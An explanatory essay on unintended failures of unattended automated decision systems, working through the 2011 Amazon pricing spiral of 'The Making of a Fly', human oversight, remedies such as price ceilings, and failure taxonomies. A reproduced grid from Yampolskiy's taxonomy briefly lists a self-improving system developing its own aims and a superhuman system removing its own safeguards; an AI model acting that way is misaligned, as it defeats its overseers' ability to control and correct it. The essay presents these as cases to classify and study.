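# Unintended failures of automated decision systems that run without human oversight, with the Amazon pricing spiral as the worked example

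## What counts as an unintended failure of an unattended system

In April 2011, the price of a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology, reached $23,698,655.93 on Amazon. Two booksellers, profnath and bordeebook, were each using a program that set its price based on the other's. The biologist Michael Eisen recounted in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that the programs raised the price in turn until somebody noticed. The Register called this a "pricing spiral" in *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011).

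Nobody wanted the price that the Amazon pricing spiral produced, and nothing in the prices suggests that either program malfunctioned. Software that makes decisions unsupervised has also produced unwanted results in share trading, public benefits, driverless cars and, more recently, AI agents. Comparing these cases requires a few defined terms, because "failure", "error", "unintended" and "oversight" each have several everyday meanings.

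### Automated decision systems

An automated decision system is software that takes or carries out decisions itself, whether it follows fixed rules written by a person or uses a model learned from data. The decision can be as small as the price of one book, as long as the output takes effect. The European Commission makes much the same distinction in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain the scope of the EU's AI Act. Under these guidelines, a decision implies a fully automated process that produces an outcome without human intervention, and a recommendation becomes a decision once software applies it automatically.

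Canada's federal government uses the term "automated decision system" more widely. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes software that merely assists an official, and its test is whether the software replaces or assists human judgment. Software that only calculates a cost from published prices and formulas does not count. A repricer (software that changes a seller's prices automatically, usually in response to competitors' prices) would meet this test, even if it only multiplies one number by another, because the choice of multiplier is somebody's judgment about how to compete, and the program applies that judgment thousands of times without consulting anyone. The guide itself does not apply to booksellers, since it concerns only government decisions about clients and employees.

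It is less obvious whether fixed rules belong in the same category as machine learning. The European Commission reads the AI Act as excluding systems that run only on rules written by people, however automatic they are. If the booksellers' programs were the simple multipliers they appear to have been, they were not AI under the Act. That boundary may be reasonable for a law that has to settle whom to regulate, but it is a poor one for studying failures. In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) deliberately include failures of ordinary software that is close enough to AI to show how AI might go wrong. They do so because the meaning of "AI" keeps shifting, and they cite the complaint of John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, that once a technique works people stop calling it AI.

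After a failure, the cause is easier to find in a system that follows simple rules than in a large learned model. Eisen worked out both booksellers' rules from about a week of published prices. He could hardly have done that with a learned model. Arnold and Toner (2021) point out in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that it is often difficult or impossible to understand why modern AI systems act as they do. But even a rule that is easy to understand can have unpredictable results. Either bookseller could have explained their own rule in one sentence without knowing how it would interact with the other's.

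### Error and failure

Engineers distinguish a failure, which is an event, from the error that makes it possible. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, defined failure in 1995 as the inability of a system or component to perform its expected function for a specified time under specified conditions. Scott and Yampolskiy adopt her definition and contrast failure with error, a static state that may lead to a failure. A repricer with no maximum price contains an error from the day its owner switches it on. Most such errors never lead to a failure. If one does, the failure is the later event in which the repricer sets an absurd price. This failure counts as post-deployment because it occurs once the system is in real use, even if the error dates from the earliest design.

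The word "expected" makes Leveson's definition hard to apply here. Profnath's program was meant to set a price slightly below bordeebook's, and it did so every day, so as a component it never failed. But profnath presumably expected the whole arrangement to help sell a book, and a book priced in the millions does not sell, so by that standard the system failed. Both readings are legitimate because Leveson's wording covers both systems and components. Under the wider reading, which is more useful, a failure is an event in which a system does not do what it was expected to do, whether or not any part of it broke.

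The problem with that reading is that people's expectations differ and often go unstated. Scott and Yampolskiy list Chinese software that blocks mention of the Tiananmen Square massacre as a failure because many Western observers would think the consequences harmful, though they concede that it does exactly what its operators want. That definition is too broad to be of much use here, because the censorship may be wrong but it was intended.

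### Three meanings of "unintended"

An outcome can be called unintended because nobody wanted it, because nobody foresaw it, or because nobody could have foreseen it with reasonable care. Some outcomes are unwanted but foreseen, such as crashes, which everyone who plans a road system knows will happen. Leveson, whom Scott and Yampolskiy quote, defines an accident as an undesired and unplanned event that causes a certain level of loss but need not be unexpected.

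Scott and Yampolskiy call a failure "accidental" if no one could reasonably have foreseen it, and "negligent" if no one foresaw it but someone could have, and perhaps should have. They do not mean either word in its legal sense. The distinction is useful, but it depends on a judgment that people make after the failure, when they already know what happened. Arnold and Toner observe that even the *Challenger* disaster and the Chernobyl meltdown can look predictable and preventable in retrospect.

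It is safer to start from the weakest of the three meanings, in which an outcome is unintended if no one who built, configured or ran the system was aiming for it. An outcome can be unintended in this sense whether or not someone is to blame for it.

The price of *The Making of a Fly* was surely unwanted, and almost surely unforeseen, since it climbed for days before anyone corrected it. Neither seller could have worked out the spiral in advance, because neither could see the other's pricing rule. But both could have foreseen the general danger of letting a program follow a stranger's price, which might one day be wrong because of something as simple as a misplaced decimal point. Eisen noted that neither program had a "built-in sanity check". A simple maximum price would have caught both a typing mistake and the spiral.

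### Human oversight

Human oversight means that a person can see a decision, judge it, and stop or reverse it in time to matter. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines it similarly in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): at least one human operator monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene.

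Human oversight is strongest when a person approves each decision before it takes effect. It is weaker when the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can stop it, or when someone reviews the results afterwards, perhaps only as monthly totals. At the lowest level, nobody checks the system at all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the customary labels "in the loop", "on the loop" and "over the loop" for approval, monitoring and review of overall performance, and describes how each one falls short. People who must approve decisions quickly begin to rubber-stamp them, people who monitor lose their vigilance, and people who review aggregate figures learn of harm to individuals late.

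*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows a taxonomy by Baum and Laux, who argue that these arrangements do not belong on one scale because approving and monitoring differ in kind. An approver is part of the process, which cannot produce an output without them, while a monitor corrects it from outside. On their account, a person who routinely approves everything is only a gate and provides no oversight. This is a good objection to ranking systems by the human's place in the system's design, but a weaker one to ranking them by what share of the decisions a person actually examines, and how soon.

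*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions that a person overseeing a system must meet to be effective. The person must have some action available that would avert the risk (causal power) and be able to carry it out (self-control). They must also know that the risk is imminent and which action would help (epistemic access), and they must want to help (fitting intentions). Either of the two booksellers could have corrected the price in a minute, and they probably met every condition except epistemic access.

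The person responsible for an automated system can easily miss its errors. Suppose a bookshop lets a program change 10,000 prices every night and makes one manager responsible for them. At ten seconds per price, checking one night's changes would take her nearly 28 hours, by which time the program would have run again, so she checks a sample. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10% as an example of a rate for sampling decision logs. At that rate, she would check 1,000 prices each morning, which would take almost three hours. A single wrong price would have a one-in-ten chance of appearing in each morning's sample and a roughly even chance of being missed for a whole week. Monitoring the average price wouldn't help either, because one book going from $100 to $127 moves the average across 10,000 titles by only about a quarter of a cent.

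The manager could set an alarm, but one that goes off only when a price doubles overnight would never catch a book that climbs 27% a night. A $500 ceiling would stop the same book on the twelfth night if it started at $30. This ceiling is a hard limit, a fixed bound that the software cannot cross without a person. Without one, the manager has the authority to change any price in the shop but in practice won't see the one that needs changing.

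Something similar happened in Poland's public employment services. The EDPS reports that between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Client advisors had the authority to override it, but they had excessive workloads, insufficient training and no clear guidelines on when to step in. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides, so an advisor who spotted a bad classification might still not have been free to change it.

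*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that the EDPS quotes at length, argues that the difficulty goes deeper than staffing. Organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure the machine is doing it properly. Operators cannot check in real time that a computer is following its rules. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". With book prices, this is sometimes very easy. Anyone who looked at the $23 million price would have seen that it was wrong, but nobody was checking. Bainbridge's point does hold at $200, which would look like a high but plausible price for an out-of-print scientific book.

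Leaving software unattended is not in itself a mistake. The EDPS accepts lighter checks where little is at stake. It also warns against using oversight to make up for bad design, and says a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly should not be in production until it is fixed.

### Goal, rule and outcome

Many failures of unattended systems arise from a gap between what the owner wants and what the program does. Profnath presumably wanted its prices on Amazon to be competitive. A program cannot carry out a goal in that form, so it needs a rule to stand in for it. Profnath's rule was to set the price about 0.17% below the other seller's.

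The rule was a reasonable stand-in for the goal. A competitor's price usually carries some information about what a book is worth, because the competitor has considered costs or what buyers will pay, and a slightly lower price will look like a bargain. The rule stops standing in for the goal when the competitor's price carries no such information. A shop assistant given the same instruction would have known its purpose and stopped to ask long before the price reached a million dollars.

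Arnold and Toner call this a failure of specification, meaning that the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. They argue that the most treacherous cases are those in which a rule seems to capture what people want but captures only part of it. For example, social media platforms told their algorithms to recommend engaging content and found that conspiracy theories and hate speech were highly engaging. Arnold and Toner are writing about machine learning, but a rule that a bookseller typed into a settings page can fail in the same way.

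Researchers at the AI company DeepMind have made a similar three-way division, according to Analytics India Magazine, between the ideal specification (the "wishes"), the design specification (the "blueprint") and the revealed specification (the "behaviour"). The first two correspond closely to goal and rule, but the third is narrower than outcome, as the book's pricing shows. Each program behaved exactly as its blueprint specified, but the two together produced the outcome, so testing either one alone would have revealed no fault.

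The two pricing programs formed a feedback loop, in which a system's output returns, directly or through other systems, as part of its next input. A change keeps growing without any further push from outside if each pass through the loop enlarges it, and dies away if each pass shrinks it. Profnath's and bordeebook's programs each took the other seller's price as input, and each full round raised both prices by about 27%.

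## The $23.7 million book: how two pricing rules drove each other up

### What Eisen saw

Michael Eisen, who studies fruit flies at the University of California, Berkeley, came across the spiral when a postdoc in his lab wanted to buy an extra copy of a reference book. The book, Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, came out in 1992 at $32.95, according to a post of the same title on the technology newsletter site AskWoody. In April 2011 Amazon listed 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones. The sellers of the new copies were profnath, which was asking $1,730,045.91, and bordeebook, which was asking $2,198,177.95 plus $3.99 for shipping.

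Eisen first suspected a graduate student's joke, but there were two sellers, both established businesses. Profnath had over 8,000 ratings from the past year and bordeebook had 125,000. When he reloaded the page the next day, both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million, and the gap between them had shrunk from more than $400,000 to less than $5,000. By the end of that day, bordeebook had raised its price again, to $3,536,675.57. According to John Sutter's report for CNN, *Amazon seller lists book at $23,698,655.93* (2011), Eisen tracked the prices from 8 to 18 April.

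Bordeebook's price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93. Profnath's copy was then listed at more than $18 million, according to Now I Know's *The Making of a Million-Dollar Fly*. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97.

Eisen wrote only that somebody had noticed. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, credits profnath, and the prices support this. Profnath's price fell first, to $106.23. Bordeebook's new price, $134.97, was exactly 1.270589 times that, the same multiple it had used all week, so its program apparently followed profnath's price down as it had followed it up. One person therefore corrected both prices by changing profnath's, and bordeebook's rule stayed the same.

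### One round of price changes

Once a day, profnath's program set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Several hours later, bordeebook's program set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. These two changes make up one round. If bordeebook's price is B at the start of a round, profnath moves to 0.9983 × B, and bordeebook then moves to

1.270589 × 0.9983 × B = 1.268429 × B.

Each full round multiplies both sellers' prices by the same growth factor, 1.268429. After n rounds, each price is 1.268429ⁿ times its starting value, so prices double about every 2.9 rounds.

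The prices from the first two days fit this well. Starting from bordeebook's $2,198,177.95, the rules give $2,194,441 for profnath, then $2,788,233 for bordeebook, then $2,783,493 for profnath. The last two are the prices just under $2.8 million that Eisen found when he reloaded the page, and they are $4,740 apart. Bordeebook's next price should be $3,536,675, within a dollar of the one he recorded.

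Eight more rounds from the recorded $3,536,675.57 give the following prices, to the nearest dollar:

| Round | Profnath (0.9983 × bordeebook) | Bordeebook (1.270589 × profnath) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,530,663 | $4,486,022 |
| 2 | $4,478,396 | $5,690,200 |
| 3 | $5,680,527 | $7,217,615 |
| 4 | $7,205,345 | $9,155,032 |
| 5 | $9,139,469 | $11,612,508 |
| 6 | $11,592,767 | $14,729,642 |
| 7 | $14,704,602 | $18,683,505 |
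| 8 | $18,651,743 | $23,698,700 |

The last figure is $44 more than the recorded peak, an error of about two parts in a million. Rounding could explain all of it, because Eisen gives bordeebook's factor to six decimal places, and over eight rounds the missing digits could add up to as much as $75. Adam Goucher, who read Eisen's post on a mathematics mailing list, also found that the ratios varied by about one part in a million, for no reason he could see. The timing also fits, since these eight rounds and the two before them make ten, and 18 April is ten days after 8 April.

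Nobody recorded how the spiral began. If it started from $134.97, the price to which bordeebook later returned, it needed about 51 rounds to reach the peak. At one round a day, it would have begun around 26 February, about 41 days before anyone in Eisen's lab looked. This estimate depends much more on the pace than on the starting price. Starting from the original $32.95 would add only six rounds, but if there were several rounds a day early on, the spiral would have begun much later.

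The spiral may also have started from a price that was already absurd. In *What causes crazy-high prices on Wayfair and Amazon?*, Morris (2020) explains that small sellers sometimes set outrageous prices on out-of-stock items because this is quicker than taking the listings down. If one of the two booksellers had done that, or had mistyped a price, the other's program would have used that price like any other.

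Starting from $134.97, bordeebook's price would have been only $904 after eight rounds, but it would have passed $1 million in the 38th. The last three rounds added more than half of the final $23.7 million. Morris remarks that the programs could have continued into the billions if nobody had noticed, and $1 billion was only 16 rounds away.

### After the correction

The price soon rose from $134.97, and Anderson found it at $237.19 on 23 April. The original two rules do not produce that price. Starting from $134.97, they lead to about $171, then $217, then $275. Something else had changed. Perhaps one seller had changed its rule, or a new seller had arrived.

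Later that day, commenters in the MetaFilter discussion thread *Your price is lifting mine higher* (2011) reported that the book was back up to almost $1,000 and that only one seller was left. On 26 April, The Register found that profnath was gone and bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy, while a third seller offered one in better condition for $197.67. The same day, AskWoody gave bordeebook's price as $976.98 for both new and used copies, and concluded that some other feedback loop was still pushing the price up.

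A default price seems more likely to me than a second spiral, but the evidence is thin. One of the MetaFilter commenters found an unrelated self-help book among the seller's other stock at $956.98, the same price to the cent. Two such books would be very unlikely to reach the same price by reacting to rivals, but they easily could if the program set a fixed price for any title that nobody else was selling. Such a default could also start a spiral as soon as a rival with a program like profnath's listed a copy. From $956.98, the original rules would have taken 43 rounds to reach the peak.

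### When prices grow, shrink or stay put

The same calculation works for any two sellers who each multiply the other's price by a fixed number. Whatever the starting price, prices grow without limit if the product of the two numbers is greater than 1, shrink towards zero if it is less than 1, and stay the same after the first round if it is exactly 1.

Either seller's rule would have been harmless against a rival whose price stayed fixed. But with profnath pricing at 0.9983 times bordeebook's price, bordeebook could have added at most 0.17% to profnath's price without starting a spiral. With bordeebook pricing at 1.270589 times profnath's price, profnath would have had to undercut bordeebook by at least 21.3% to stop prices from rising. A 22% discount would have made both prices fall by about 0.9% a round.

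The rules also had to work in percentages. *The Genetics of Book Price Design* (2011), by the rare-book dealer Dan Gregory, describes two shortcuts that novice sellers take. A novice who sees an obscure book listed at $50 might ask $49 for a copy, to look like the best bargain, or $55, to suggest a better copy or a better bookseller. If one program always set its price $1 below its rival's and the other always set its price $5 above, each round would add $4, and 51 rounds would raise a price of $134.97 to $338.97. At one round a day, the price would take more than 16,000 years to reach $23.7 million.

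The more often the programs react, the less time people have to notice a spiral. One round a day is slow for software. Sellers can update their prices every 20 minutes, according to Amazon documentation cited in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2016). At that pace, a spiral could go through 51 rounds in 17 hours.

### A third seller

Eisen thought that even more bizarre things could happen with more than two sellers, and that they would be harder to work out afterwards. One difficulty would be telling which price each program was following. Profnath's rule may have been to undercut bordeebook specifically, whichever other new copy was cheapest, or whichever was most expensive. These rules all give the same price when only two new copies are on sale, but not when there are three.

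Suppose a third bookseller joins with its own pricing program. The newcomer bases its price on profnath's, bordeebook bases its price on the newcomer's, and profnath bases its price on bordeebook's. The growth factor is now the product of three numbers. If the newcomer undercuts profnath by 10%, the factor is 0.9983 × 0.9 × 1.270589, or about 1.14, so prices still rise by about 14% a round even though two of the three sellers are undercutting someone. Prices would fall only if the newcomer undercut profnath by more than 21%.

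Now suppose instead that the third seller has no program and leaves a new copy at $100. A fixed price like this stops a spiral only if the other sellers' programs give it some weight. If the other two follow the cheapest rival, profnath asks $99.83, bordeebook asks $126.84, and the prices stay there. If they follow the average of their rivals' prices, they settle at about $120 and $139. If they follow the most expensive rival, the $100 copy has no effect and the spiral continues.

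Amazon's page already listed fifteen cheaper used copies, starting at $35.54, but the two programs evidently ignored them. If bordeebook's program had followed the cheapest copy of any kind, it would have set a price of 1.270589 × $35.54, or $45.16, and profnath's would have set $45.08. If profnath's program had done so instead, it would have set $35.48, and bordeebook's would have set $45.08. Either change would have ended the spiral within one round, even from $23.7 million, because one program would no longer have based its price on the other's. This assumes that the seller of the cheapest used copy was not following the prices of the two new ones.

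### Measurements and guesses

Eisen measured the two factors and the order in which the prices changed. He never saw either program, but it is hard to think of an explanation other than automated pricing for ratios that held to about one part in a million while prices rose more than tenfold. Profnath's motive is fairly easy to guess, since it presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. It is harder to explain why Bordeebook always set a higher price than its only rival.

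Eisen's preferred explanation is that bordeebook did not have the book. It had seen profnath's listing, added one of its own and relied on its many good ratings to attract a buyer. If someone ordered the book, bordeebook would have to buy profnath's copy and send it on, so its price had to cover that cost.

The size of the mark-up supports this. Chen and colleagues report that Amazon took 15% of the sale price in most categories, plus $1.35 on each book. If similar fees applied in 2011, bordeebook would have kept $113.37 from a sale at $134.97. Buying profnath's copy for $106.23 would have left it with $7.14, before any difference in postage. A mark-up of 27% is therefore about what a reseller without stock would need to make a small profit.

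Bordeebook may instead have priced its copy high to make it seem special. Gregory says some booksellers deliberately ask more than everyone else for this reason, and that it can work. Such a seller might well have the book on the shelf. AskWoody found that bordeebook still listed a new copy on 26 April, when nobody else did. This also counts slightly against Eisen's guess, because there was no longer another new copy on Amazon for bordeebook to buy. But if the listing was automatic, it may have stayed up after the other copy was gone.

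Eisen was careful to present his explanation as a guess, but people who retold it later were less careful. AskWoody swapped the two sellers and said bordeebook owned the book. A commenter on Language Log's *Book price puzzle* (2022) stated as fact that one program belonged to "the guy with the book" and the other to a reseller.

The Language Log post concerns another out-of-print book, which cost $33,634.25 on Amazon and $17.76 elsewhere. One commenter suggested that two resellers each expected to buy the book from the other and added 10%. Prices would then grow by a factor of 1.21 per round and could climb from $17.76 to $33,634.25 in about 40 rounds. Another commenter thought somebody had pasted a stock number into the price column of a spreadsheet. Either explanation could account for that price, but Eisen could rule out a pasting error as the cause of the daily rises because he had watched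 the same two ratios recur for days.

None of these accounts reports a sale at any of the extreme prices, and Now I Know sees no reason to think there was one. Buyers are the last check on a price that is too high, and even a willing buyer might not be able to complete the purchase. More than two years earlier, according to Now I Know, a man tried to buy a CD-ROM listed on Amazon for $2.9 billion, and Amazon cancelled the order a few days later. The spiral probably did no more harm than a lost sale, since a lab that wanted the book could not sensibly buy either new copy.

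### What could have stopped it

The obvious fix is a maximum price. Victor Rosenman, the chief executive of Feedvisor, which sells pricing software to Amazon sellers, told Sutter that sellers can easily avoid million-dollar books by setting ceilings and floors, and called not doing so "a very basic mistake". If profnath alone had capped its price at $500, bordeebook's would have stopped at $635.29. Neither copy would have been likely to sell at those prices when a used one was $35.54, so a maximum limits the damage but doesn't find the right price.

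The effect of a maximum price also depends on what the program does when it reaches it. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026), people designed pricing rules on a dashboard modelled on commercial ones. When a rule produced a price above the upper limit, the program could charge the maximum, drop to the minimum or keep its current price. Charging the maximum or keeping the current price would have halted the Amazon spiral, while dropping to the minimum would have restarted it. With limits of $50 and $500, bordeebook's price would have climbed for nine rounds, dropped back to $50 in the tenth and started climbing again.

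A maximum price is a problem for honest sellers because some items really are expensive. In 1998 Gregory's firm offered a first edition of *Moby-Dick* for $150,000, and it sold at once. Morris describes cabinets priced as high as $14,500 on the furniture site Wayfair. The prices set off a conspiracy theory, but Wayfair said the cabinets were industrial-grade and correctly priced. A single maximum for a whole shop would either block such items or be too high to protect the cheap ones. Setting a maximum for each item takes work, but the manager of the shop with 10,000 titles would have to do it only once, not every night. She could save most of that work by letting the software set each maximum at, say, ten times the publisher's original price. For *The Making of a Fly*, the maximum would have been $329.50. She would then need to make exceptions only for rare books, which she probably prices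 by hand anyway.

A percentage limit on daily price changes would have slowed the spiral but not stopped it. If neither program had been able to raise its price by more than 10% a day, both prices would still have grown by 10% a day. The climb from $134.97 to the peak would have taken 127 days instead of 51, giving people more time to notice. A dollar limit works much better. Rosenman said that prices normally move by a dollar here and there, or perhaps $10. If bordeebook's program could have added no more than $10 a day, its price after 51 days would have been at most $644.97. But a dollar limit has to suit the item, because a $10 change is large for a paperback and trivial for a cabinet.

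Either kind of limit would hurt a seller whose market really had moved. If her rivals' cheap copies sold out and the next cheapest cost three times as much, she would need 12 days to catch up at 10% a day, and a reseller could buy her copy in the meantime. A limit that also applied to price cuts would be worse. Profnath's price fell from over $18 million to $106.23 in a day, and at 10% a day the same correction would have taken almost four months. A person must be able to override the limit, and it makes sense to apply it only to increases.

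Comparing the new copies' prices with those of used copies would have caught the problem most directly. When Eisen's lab found the book, the cheaper of the two new copies cost almost 49,000 times as much as the cheapest used one. A rule capping new copies at ten times the price of the cheapest used one would have set the limit at $355.40. Starting from $134.97, bordeebook's price would have reached that limit in the fifth round. The limit would also adjust as used prices changed, whereas a fixed maximum can become outdated.

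But the comparison is useful only if the used price is reasonable. Gregory complains that pricing programs ignore edition and condition, and this rule would have limited his *Moby-Dick* to ten times the price of a battered paperback. He also notes that many used books sell for a penny, with the profit coming from the shipping charge, so the rule would cap a new copy at ten cents. Some books have no used copies for sale. Software may also set the used prices. A week after the correction, bordeebook's own used copy cost nearly five times as much as a better one. An honest seller would do better to use the comparison to flag prices for review than to have the program enforce it as a limit.

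The remaining option is to alert a person. An alert that goes off when a price doubles within a week would have caught this spiral in its third round, at about $275 if it began at $134.97, and would not have blocked any legitimate price. But checking alerts takes up the seller's time. Rosenman thought that nobody could keep track of prices by hand for more than 100 items, and Gregory's firm, which does price by hand, can't afford to sell any book for less than $10. If 1% of 10,000 titles set off the alert each day, the manager would have 100 messages to read, and she might begin to approve prices without checking them. She would decide better and faster if each message included the price of the cheapest used copy, because $275 looks much less plausible beside another copy for $35.54.

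An alert also has to reach somebody in time. A message the manager read the next morning would have been soon enough with one round a day, but with a round every 20 minutes, the price could go from $275 to about $1.4 million in the 12 hours before she read it. The program could hold the old price until she answers, which would make the alert a hard limit, but then a seller who was asleep or on holiday would also miss the increases she wanted.

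## How the schemes for classifying failures handle the book

The right remedy for the spiral depends on what kind of failure it was. If the fault was a missing maximum price, either seller could have fixed it on a settings page. But neither could have found the fault by testing their own program if it lay in the combination of the two sellers' pricing rules. Scott and Yampolskiy hope that a failure's class will point to a response, and that developers will check for known classes of failure while they are still building.

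The book is a fair test of such schemes because its mechanism is well established, and anyone can recompute the spiral from two multipliers. Most incidents reach the public through news stories whose writers never saw how the system worked, so a scheme that can't classify the book well is unlikely to classify those incidents any better.

### When the fault arose

One of the simplest schemes is a grid of eight cells. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, asks how an AI system became dangerous and at what stage. Three of his columns cover causes outside the system, and the fourth, "independently", covers changes that a system makes to itself. With an example of his in each cell, the grid looks like this:

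| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | A programmer sabotages the software | A bug, or a goal that doesn't match human values | A complete AI arrives from an unknown source | A self-improving system develops aims of its own |
| After deployment | A hacker takes the system over | A design mistake that nobody detected does harm | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware | A superhuman system removes its own safeguards |

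The book's price spiral belongs under "by mistake, after deployment". There is no sign of sabotage or a hardware fault, and the two multipliers stayed the same all week, so neither program was rewriting its own rule. Yampolskiy also includes in this category badly thought-out user commands that look obviously disastrous in retrospect. Telling a program to charge 27% more than another seller, with no upper limit, fits that description.

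The choice of column is easier to defend than the choice of row. Yampolskiy defines the rows as the stages at which a system acquires its undesirable properties, so every design mistake should go in the upper row. But he lists design mistakes in both, in the upper row when somebody makes them and in the lower row when they go undetected until the system is in use and do harm. He concedes that the division is not clear-cut and that problems can enter at both stages.

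There are at least three ways to date the fault behind the spiral. Each program lacked an effective maximum price from the day its owner switched it on, which suggests the upper row. If bordeebook bought its program from a software company, though, the program was arguably in use from the day the company released it, and the 27% mark-up was a setting the customer chose after deployment, which suggests the lower row. The fault can also be dated from the growth factor, 1.268429, which neither program contained. It arose only when each program was following the other, and by then both were in use. This is the best reason for choosing the lower row, because it dates the fault itself and not just the harm.

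The columns overlap too. The spiral could also go under "environment", Yampolskiy's column for causes in a system's surroundings, because bordeebook's program was part of the surroundings of profnath's. His remark that groups of AIs may become dangerous even if each one is safe describes the spiral better than anything under "by mistake", but he was writing about self-improving systems of superhuman ability. He accepts that most problems would fit several cells, and says he put each where it was most likely to occur.

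### Accident or negligence

Three years later, Scott and Yampolskiy replaced the grid with four sets of codes. A failure gets at least one code for its consequences, one for how far people intended it, one for how hard it was to prevent, and one for when in the product's life the fault entered.

Each consequence code combines a kind of harm with the level at which it falls: an individual, a corporation or a community. The book gets the code CCF because a seller who lost a sale suffered a financial consequence at the level of a corporation, which here means a legal structure of any size for doing business. The codes do not show the scale of the harm. CCF is also one of the codes that Scott and Yampolskiy give to the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, in which the Dow Jones share index fell by about 9%.

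Whether the human intention counts as "accidental" or "negligent" depends on how precisely a person has to foresee the failure. The booksellers could have foreseen the general danger of following a stranger's price, but not this particular spiral. Foreseeing the general kind of failure seems the fairer standard, since hardly anyone foresees an accident in detail, and by that standard both sellers were negligent.

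Bordeebook had more reason to foresee the spiral than the seller undercutting it. A seller whose program always undercuts will expect prices to drift down, and is more likely to think of setting a minimum than a maximum. Bordeebook was marking up a rival's price by 27%, and could have asked what would happen if the rival was undercutting it by a percent or so in return. Multiplying 1.27 by 0.99 gives about 1.26, so each round of repricing would raise both prices by about 26%. In bordeebook's defence, a seller who wants to be the cheapest normally has to undercut the cheapest rival, and a bookseller that adds 27% is seldom the cheapest. But when only two new copies are on sale, each seller is the other's only rival for a buyer who wants a new copy.

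Scott and Yampolskiy's examples don't settle whether the book's case was negligent or accidental. One failure they code as negligent is a sign whose Welsh text read "I am not in the office at the moment", evidently because somebody had printed a translator's automatic reply. The book's case is similar because a person let an automatic output through without looking at it. But they code the case of a robot vacuum cleaner that spread dog mess through a house as accidental, even though its maker could surely have foreseen the problem. They admit that their coding of both intention and preventability is partly subjective.

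Preventability has four degrees, from "trivially preventable" to "unpreventable". For this book the failure was trivially preventable, because either seller could have set a maximum price. For a shop's whole stock, the next degree, "preventable with some difficulty", is more accurate, because useful maximums differ between titles. If preventing the failure means knowing about the loop in advance, it was very difficult, because each seller would have needed to know the other's pricing rule. A preventability rating therefore means little unless whoever assigns it specifies the remedy and who would have applied it.

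A maximum price also works when nobody has foreseen what will push the price up. This supports Scott and Yampolskiy's claim that intention and preventability are independent. They classify a typing error that made a computer opponent too easy to beat as both accidental and trivially preventable. Someone who thinks the spiral was a pure accident could classify it the same way.

The last set of codes covers the stages of concept, design, development, testing, operation and decommissioning. The rule with no limit was a design decision if the sellers wrote their own programs, and an operating decision if they filled in a form in somebody else's. Adding a maximum price would have cost about the same at any time, although Scott and Yampolskiy repeat a common claim that an error costs ten times as much to fix at each stage as at the one before. By that claim, the maximum would have cost a thousand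 times as much to add in operation as in design, three stages earlier. The claim fits software that programmers have to take apart again better than it fits a setting that a seller can change.

The book would be coded roughly as CCF (a corporation's financial loss), AN (negligent), PT (trivially preventable) and LO (introduced in operation). None of these codes indicates that two programs were involved, so a bookseller who typed $2,000 instead of $20 and never noticed could receive the same four.

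### Incident record 528

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harms and failures involving AI. Each record describes one incident and links to reports about it, and many records also classify the incident. The book's case is incident 528, titled *Amazon Algorithmic Pricing Allegedly Hiked up Price of Reference Book to Millions*. Several of the record's basic facts are wrong.

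The record dates the incident to 8 April 2023, but both reports it links to, Eisen's blog post and a Wired article, are from 2011. The day and month match the start of Eisen's observations, so an editor probably entered the wrong year. Anyone who uses the database to count incidents by year will count this one under 2023 instead of 2011.

The record also lists Amazon as the system's developer, deployer and harmed party. Eisen describes two outside booksellers, each with its own program, and nobody has established who wrote either one. The record's description does mention two sellers, but it has them using a paid service and attributes the pricing algorithm to Amazon. This may come from the Wired article, which opens with two booksellers "using Amazon's algorithmic pricing". The most likely victims were the two sellers and the lab that wanted a copy, though Amazon may have lost a commission.

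These mistakes matter to anyone who uses the records to compare companies. A search for failures of Amazon's own software would return this one, and a search for failures caused by small firms using pricing programs would presumably miss it.

The classification is better than the facts around it, and follows a scheme from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) was built to organize the many competing lists of AI risks, and by March 2026 it had collected 1,725 risks from 74 of them. Its causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. Each of these three axes also has an "other" level, and every risk gets exactly one level per axis. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains, such as misinformation or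 privacy and security, and then into subdomains.

The database uses a version of this scheme adapted for incidents, and software assigned the classes, using work by Simon Mylius. It labelled record 528 "AI", "unintentional" and "post-deployment", and placed the incident in subdomain 7.3, "lack of capability or robustness".

"Unintentional" is the right label for the book's price. The axis separates expected outcomes of pursuing a goal from unexpected ones, so if a bookseller knew that her program would occasionally set an absurd price and accepted that, the failure would count as intentional even though she never aimed for one.

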